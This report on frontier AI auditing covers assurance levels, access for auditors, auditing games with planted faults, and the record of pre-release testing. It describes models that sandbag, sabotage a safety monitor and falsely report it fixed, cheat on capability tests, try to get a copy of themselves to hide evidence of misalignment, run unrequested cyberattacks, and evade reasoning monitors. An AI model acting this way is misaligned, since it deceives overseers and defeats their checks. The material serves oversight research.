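- Once or twice a year, they would examine governance, safety culture, security and the company's plans for responding to incidents.
- A major training run, a release, further training of an existing model or a serious incident would prompt a separate review.
- Automated tools would continuously watch the behaviour of the public service, its configuration and the way people use it.

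Even a part of the company that changes slowly may need more frequent checks if a failure there would do great harm or if the audit aims for a higher level of assurance.

Other industries already withdraw approval when circumstances change. An aviation company that no longer meets the requirements after a reorganisation has to apply for an amended certificate. But AI developers change their systems far more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. Auditors will spend their time on trivial updates if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, small changes could add up to a different product under an old certificate. The triggers UK AISI has outlined, such as a new best score on general benchmarks, are a starting point, but they would miss a change such as a relaxed filter.

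Auditors can monitor a company through people or technology. Resident examiners, such as those at large banks and American nuclear power plants, see changes as they happen and can ask about them. A data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, could send a small, agreed set of facts out of a data centre without letting outsiders send commands in. Those facts could, for instance, confirm that the computers there are still running the audited model. A cryptographic commitment, roughly a digital fingerprint of a system, would reveal later changes without disclosing the system. Proofs based on such fingerprints still need too much computing power to be practical at scale.

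None of these methods fully solves what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. At the higher levels, an auditor has to show that nothing important is missing from the evidence, which is hard when an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers as one remedy, because it may be easier to find someone who knows about an omission than to find the omission itself.

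An auditor who detects a change also needs a suitable test to tell whether it matters. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Continuous monitoring may therefore produce many alerts that nobody can interpret in time.

### How the forecasts of January 2026 turned out

Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and in standard methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain and dependent on large investments starting soon.

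Much of the access that AAL-2 requires was in place by December 2026, but it came several months later than forecast. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's terms allow access to source code and training data, as well as discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

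An AAL-2 audit also needs breadth and a lead auditor who takes responsibility for all of it. OpenAI gave each assessor a separate question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which comes close to AAL-2 in method but not in length or scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by a team of six. That is long enough for AAL-2, but the work covers only whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and it could not finish before March 2027.

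The other condition for AAL-2, standard methods, was still unmet. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in October a group of experts in California was still considering whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the following month that no standards existed for embedded evaluations. The forecast for AAL-2 was therefore too optimistic about standards, though it was roughly right about access.

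AAL-3 was further away. It requires auditors to have the authority to examine anything in the company and continuous access to internal messages about safety. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messaging system. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to AAL-3. Employees there can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists exceptions for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The last exception conflicts with white-box access to every model. It therefore seems unlikely that any engagement will meet AAL-3 by early 2027, and neither programme does much to advance AAL-4, which depends on special hardware and cryptography.

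### Objections to the scheme

The boundaries between the levels are vague enough that two honest auditors could give the same engagement different levels. Durations overlap, so a three-month engagement could be a long AAL-1 or a short AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues, who call the levels preliminary sketches, also label access loosely. They describe AAL-1 access as black-box although it includes reasoning traces and output probabilities, which normally count as grey-box. At AAL-2 they specify grey-box access but expect auditors to use a model's internals to look for sandbagging.

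In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage concedes that the paper offers only a vision and that real standards need much more detail. He considers AEF-1, the existing voluntary standard for evaluators, an early "bronze standard". The paper proposes an oversight body that would define the levels more precisely and inspect the auditors' work. This reply is fair while the levels serve as a shared vocabulary, but it becomes inadequate once a law or contract requires a particular level, because companies would then have a reason to argue for the most generous reading.

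A single assurance level can also mislead because it doesn't show what the audit covered. An auditor might study one training run in great depth and learn nothing about the company's security. The scheme would have auditors state the scope and any exclusions next to the level, but the company may quote only the level in its marketing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern and oppose giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

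Another objection is that the higher levels are expensive. An AAL-3 engagement could cost several million dollars a year for several years, more than ten times as much as an AAL-2 audit. The authors reply that lower levels are enough where a mistaken conclusion would do less harm, and that automation may reduce costs. They also admit that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings. The fee is probably a smaller obstacle for the largest developers than the staff time and the exposure of trade secrets, but even AAL-1 could be a serious expense for a small company that has only just reached the frontier.

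Some researchers doubt that wider audits produce better knowledge. Anka Reuel of Stanford University told NPR that each step from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation to the results. Reuel co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which notes that not every author endorses every claim. Her point is a good reason to distrust a single score for a whole company, but a weaker reason not to examine the whole company, because a precise measurement of one model can't reveal an unprotected copy of the weights. Many findings about a company are also matters of record, such as whether managers approved a release before the tests were complete, and don't vary in this way.

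More fundamentally, the levels describe what goes into an audit rather than how well it works. They specify time, access and methods, but only AAL-4 includes deliberate attempts to defeat the auditors' own tools. An auditor could spend months inside a company, meet every requirement of AAL-2 and still overlook a serious fault. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point.

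Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with the same access could repeat the work, and that researchers could measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Agreement would show that the method is consistent, but both auditors might still miss the same fault. To measure how well the method finds faults, someone has to know in advance which faults are there.

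## Experiments in which auditors search for planted faults

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors cannot examine a model rigorously if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Researchers can test that claim with auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it.

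### The argument against black-box access

A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction and has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors therefore miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. With black-box access, the auditor also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

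Besides fine-tuning, white-box access lets auditors use interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity. Gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, can guide an automated search for inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to the source code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. To keep the weights from leaking, they suggest letting auditors run any procedure on the model without being able to copy it.

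Deeper access gives auditors more techniques by definition, because nobody can fine-tune a model through a chat window, but more techniques don't guarantee that auditors will find more faults. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also says that black-box results are sure to match a system's behaviour in practice. That claim is hard to defend if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in use.

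Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, bases its case on this problem of evaluation awareness. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the o3 model's reasoning. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. A tester with black-box access could not have run this experiment and would probably have underestimated the problem.

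Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being evaluated at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, its internal activations, versions with reduced safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. Some developers can suppress a model's evaluation awareness by altering its activations, and Apollo wants external evaluators to be able to do the same. Apollo has an interest in this request because it would use the access itself, but the o3 figures are at least direct measurements of what deeper access can reveal.

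### Human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game that later researchers have built on. They trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and teams of auditors tried to find the goal. It was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing the task as intended. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, since the true rate could be anywhere between about 19% and 99%.

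AI agents have since attempted the same task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to their success. Ordinary customers can use neither, so this result supports the case for giving auditors deeper access.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem, in which auditors could also wrongly conclude that a model was sandbagging. In this game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and a password restored their full performance, which proved that they had the ability. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered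 reasoning, programming, hacking, advanced science and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the blue team also had a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the probability the team gave that each model was sandbagging.

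| Model | What it really was | Estimate without fine-tuning | Estimate with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tests only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with a habit of switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a padded copy of the comparison model | 95% | 95% |

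The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without fine-tuning and two with it, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. It caught one of the two sandbaggers each time, Oak without fine-tuning and Cedar with it, and the number of honest models it wrongly accused fell from three to two. Its correct verdict on Oak rested mainly on a reasoning test in which Oak wasn't sandbagging. Before fine-tuning, the team considered Cedar the only model fit for deployment, although Cedar was sandbagging.

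In the first phase, the team flagged half the sandbaggers and every honest model. An audit with that many false alarms can be worse than no audit, because if those rates held in general, a flag would halve the odds that a model was sandbagging. Five models are far too few to estimate such rates, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules required high estimates to win.

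The auditors expected to find sandbagging, and harmless oddities looked like evidence of it. Yew was the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An automated agent that compared transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious because it was so close to half.

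The black-box methods worked poorly. Reading transcripts revealed nothing suspicious about Cedar, whose wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model. Changing the prompt was no more reliable, since some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even when the added text had nothing to do with the task.

The team had more useful evidence from probes, simple statistical detectors it had trained to pick out internal activity associated with dishonesty. Their readings were clearly raised for Cedar on many tests. But the double negatives used by Baobab and Oak also set off the probes, and the team had no good way to correct for this. It therefore gave the probes little weight, even though they were right about Cedar. Access to the model's internals didn't help much here because the team couldn't establish how far to trust the probes.

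Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example was the most effective method. It raised Cedar's scores sharply, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking tests. Taylor and colleagues later found that one example would have raised Oak's score on those tests by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it. With more time, the team would probably also have cleared Yew. The method still produced some false signals, because models that aren't sandbagging can improve too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science questions. Other kinds of training were less useful. Training models not to refuse requests recovered none of the hidden performance, and training on one task didn't reliably expose a model that sandbagged only on another.

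Fine-tuning removed sandbagging more reliably than it identified which models had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task as a precaution. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can then use the higher score, whatever caused the improvement. The fine-tuning result is strong evidence for giving capability testers fine-tuning access, although sandbagging controlled by a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises naturally.

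The outcome also depended on how hard the red team tried. In an earlier 40-hour trial with simpler models, black-box methods detected one of two sandbagging models, raised moderate suspicion of the other and produced no false alarms.

### Automated auditors

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same auditing game as often as they like, whereas human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and access to training data found the hidden goal that Marks and colleagues had planted in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to stick to its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may be too favourable.

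Anthropic tested two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looked for unspecified problems in hundreds of parallel conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on a larger scale. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making more than 11,000 investigations in all. The agent made ten guesses at the end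 of each investigation, and another model judged whether any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Type of tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three, without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
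| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. User-turn sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer. These tools helped only when a second model generated a wide range of inputs for them. Without the second model, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

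White-box tools, which read or changed the models' internals, were less successful. The five tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

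The right tool made a large difference in individual cases. Some models argued against AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. This rose to eight runs with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features, 14 with one that describes the activity in words, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped find it, but user-turn sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

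The agent sometimes had good evidence but failed to understand it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A white-box tool detected internal activity related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Other tools gave it false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

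These results test only part of Casper and colleagues' claim, though they seem to contradict it. In AuditBench, the agent couldn't fine-tune the models, which was the best method in the sandbagging game, or search their training data, which was key to finding the hidden goal. The best black-box tools also require more access than an ordinary chat window provides, so auditors may need the developer's permission to use them. An agent limited to chat would have had the 35.5% success rate.

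AuditBench is a lenient test in two ways. It counts one correct guess in ten as success, and it includes only models with a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in late 2026, and a better agent might get more out of the same tools.

### A person and an agent together

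In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's ability to detect problems and reported that the service was fixed. The auditing tool Petri generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to evaluate the results.

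Bowman classified all five models correctly, which someone guessing at random would do one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, including statements of intent to sabotage, but the averages obscured it because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. Bowman found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. An outside auditor who received only summary figures would probably have missed it, so auditors also need access to individual transcripts.

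The saboteurs didn't conceal what they were doing, which made the game easier. But the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the game harder in this respect than a real audit. Treutlein and colleagues say the saboteurs would otherwise have been trivial to spot. The result is good evidence that such an audit would catch open sabotage, but little evidence about whether it would catch a model that hides its intentions.

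Petri's tests often look artificial, but outside-the-box access to information from the developer can make them more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditing agent real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts, which are a model's standing instructions. In audits for reward hacking, this raised a score for how well the tests passed as real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly.

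### What planted faults cannot show

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant one by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small part of the model's internals in a way that interpretability tools can detect. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out.

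A planted fault may be harder to find than one that arises on its own. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about doing so and auditors couldn't catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that sandbagged for its own purposes might reveal its plan in its reasoning, but it might also resist attempts to expose it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a success rate from a game can't be treated as the success rate of a real audit.

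The evidence from human auditors comes from four teams in one game, one team in another and one person in a third. Automated auditors provide far more runs, but on a narrow range of models. AuditBench's main results and both sandbaggers in the UK game are based on the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Participants also know they are in a game, so they may be quicker to suspect a model than an auditor who expects most models to be sound.

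In all these games, the planted fault was in a model. They therefore don't measure how well auditors find the organisational failures that Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels also cover, such as a test the company skipped or a model it didn't disclose.

### A behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid artificial faults by looking for unexpected behaviour in released models. They have no right answer to check against, but they can change one detail at a time and see whether the model responds differently. *User awareness in frontier models*, a 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published by Transluce, varied who the model believed it was talking to.

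They used 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general public

In the main experiment, the model received each person's name, email address and professional background in the form that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, might store them. It carried out the same four tasks for every identity, with about 100 items in each version of a task. The tasks were to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

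The average differences were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the result for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment, and they think it was almost certainly an unintended result of training.

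The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered confidence in their own behaviour in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

Newer models seldom mention the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, explicitly mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. For the latest GPT and Claude models, the figure was below 3%, although their behaviour still changed, so an auditor who relied on reading their reasoning would usually miss the effect. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Turning off Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning made little difference to the effect of Askell's identity.

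Zhong and colleagues detected a subtle behaviour through interfaces that ordinary customers can use, so black-box access can be enough if the auditor knows which detail to vary. They couldn't determine from this access why the behaviour occurs. They had also run a pilot and expanded only the tasks that showed an effect, so their results can't be used to estimate how common such effects are. Most of the tasks involved making predictions or assigning grades, which may not show how a model would act in important work.

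Many evaluators work for the kinds of organisation in the study. When Zhong and colleagues repeated it on GLM-5.2, an invented person with a Redwood Research email address produced the second-largest effect. On Claude, the same identity ranked 37th. An evaluator who tests a model from a work account may therefore see behaviour that ordinary customers don't. Repeating some tests under ordinary identities would show whether the account affected the results.

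## The record of outside testing before release

When outsiders test a new model before its release, nobody knows in advance what they should find, unlike in experiments where researchers plant a fault for auditors to look for. Readers therefore have to judge the testing by what developers and evaluators publish. System cards and evaluators' reports usually list the tests and their results. Some also give how long the testing lasted and what kind of access the evaluators had, and a few describe what the developer did next.

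### Days and weeks of access

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published dates for releases from GPT-4 onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual figures may be wrong. It also leaves out every test whose length nobody disclosed.

In 2024 METR had 12 days with OpenAI's o1-mini and six with o1-preview. In early 2025 it had seven days with GPT-4.5, and it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a week. It had more time with GPT-5, receiving a first version on 10 July 2025 and delivering preliminary results on 1 August, before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. miclchen found no recent model with a longer period of access. Most later tests were shorter, and UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

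The table combines these dates with evaluators' own reports. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it also draws on passages from Anthropic's system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A dash means these sources give no detail.

| Release | Outside evaluator | Time | Access | Main result | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Pre-release versions | Small further advances unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves | – |
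| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI; Apollo Research | Under a week each | Early version (UK AISI) | UK AISI described its alignment tests two months later | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Pre-release version | Low-risk, incremental improvement | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | Pre-release version (UK AISI) | UK AISI described its alignment tests two days after release | – |
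| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI; CAISI; Apollo Research | 3 working days; one week; under 12 days | Two pre-release versions (Apollo) | Apollo gave no formal assessment | None; release went ahead |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | METR | – | Final version; version without safeguards; raw reasoning | No reliable measurement | – |
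| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI | – | Pre-release version with filters against hacking switched off | Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (late 2026) | METR | – | Early version, better at AI research than the released one | Probably cannot fully automate AI research at Anthropic | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report | Versions with different safeguards switched off | One version rarely refused requests it should have refused | OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all |

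The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests of systemic risk. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, says that a substantially new system often needs at least that long. Every working period in the table is shorter. METR's three weeks on GPT-5 and SecureBio's 18 days on GPT-6.2 Astra both come to about 15 business days. SecureBio's eight days on GPT-5.5 included a weekend.

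Days of access are a crude measure, however, because evaluators do much of the work beforehand. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI spent five months building the simulated company network used in this test. Once a test exists, an evaluator can run it on the next model in days. METR could also judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks because it had already examined GPT-5. METR put the new model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, at 2 hours 42 minutes, and saw no change in the model's design, training incentives or means of acting that would create a new risk.

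A short test is much less useful when a model does something new. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and rerun them. They found that evaluators still typically had days rather than weeks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic called the arrangement "fairly short notice".

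### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

Better access doesn't always produce a better measurement. For a June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, along with a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. But the model cheated so often that METR could not say how capable it was.

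METR wanted to know the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, records how consistently it finishes each one, and calculates the time horizon from the results.

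For METR, cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better score. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests that would score its work. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate therefore depended on how it scored those attempts:

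| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Each treatment involves a guess about what the model could have done without cheating. The 11.3-hour figure is too low if the model could have solved the tasks it cheated on, and the 270-hour figure is far too high if it couldn't. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

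METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The judgement may well be right, but it no longer rested on an independent measurement. If the same cheating had affected OpenAI's scores, METR could not have used its own test to correct them.

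METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model cheated openly, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that a company that notices and reports such incidents would probably notice worse ones too. But METR acknowledges that, by the same reasoning, less misbehaviour in a later model could mean either that the model had improved or that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release cannot establish which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

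The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the incident exposed vulnerabilities that required strict new controls on training and evaluations. The incident is a reason to give less weight to reassurance based on a developer's reports about itself, though it doesn't refute METR's judgement, which was about detecting catastrophic misalignment.

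Other evaluators have met the same difficulty. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of a task affect how often cheating happens, so evaluators may be able to reduce it. But rewriting and rerunning 100 tasks takes time that a release schedule may not allow.

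### GPT-6 Astra and two views of its conduct

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular tested the model on current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on easy, medium and hard challenges. Neither Astra nor the comparison model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

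The outside testers broadly agreed with OpenAI about Astra's capabilities, but the model's conduct is harder to agree on. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out supply-chain attacks on targets nobody had asked it to attack, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

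Astra behaved about twice as well as its predecessor by OpenAI's measure and more than four times as badly by UK AISI's. Both results can be correct, because the tests covered different situations. OpenAI's simulation drew on ordinary programming work, whereas UK AISI examined conduct in simulated attacks, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Astra was also better at hacking than its predecessor, and a model must be able to complete an attack to be counted in a test like UK AISI's. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the public version would misbehave in normal use. Together they show that whether Astra is "better aligned" depends on the situation, which readers would not have learned from OpenAI's headline claims alone.

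The finding became public 25 days after the release. OpenAI may have known about it sooner, because the system card already contained sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI also revised the card after publication. On 9 September it added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. On 22 September it corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. These corrections are useful, but customers who decided to use the model on the first day had relied on the earlier text.

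Even with wider access, outsiders may also be unable to rely on what a model's reasoning shows. Permission to read that reasoning was the main improvement in access in 2025. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to underperform on tests without being caught, it succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. Even so, evaluators have less reason than before to trust reasoning that looks innocent.

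Three days before UK AISI published its finding, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The cause was at least partly political. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the US government had asked developers not to share models with the British institute before release. The US withdrew the request in October, and UK AISI's results appeared in OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A government institute with some of the strongest tests in the field can evidently lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

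### A verdict withheld

Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo had even less testing time than these dates suggest and declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic's system card explains that Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

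The model's ability to recognise tests probably made that shortage of time worse. In UK AISI's tests, the same model usually recognised evaluations. Apollo would therefore have had to build more convincing tests, or alter the model's awareness of being tested and measure the effect, and either would have taken more than a few days.

Apollo was right not to issue a weak verdict that others could have quoted as a strong one. But Anthropic released the model on schedule without a verdict. An evaluator's refusal to reach a conclusion can affect a release only if someone has agreed beforehand what will happen next. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can publish the refusal, as Anthropic did, and still release the model.

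More often, evaluators publish a conclusion and state their doubts. METR thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but said it was uncertain. Mowshowitz complains that METR seems to have run few tests and relied on nearly anecdotal evidence. Some of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, which had reported, for instance, that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

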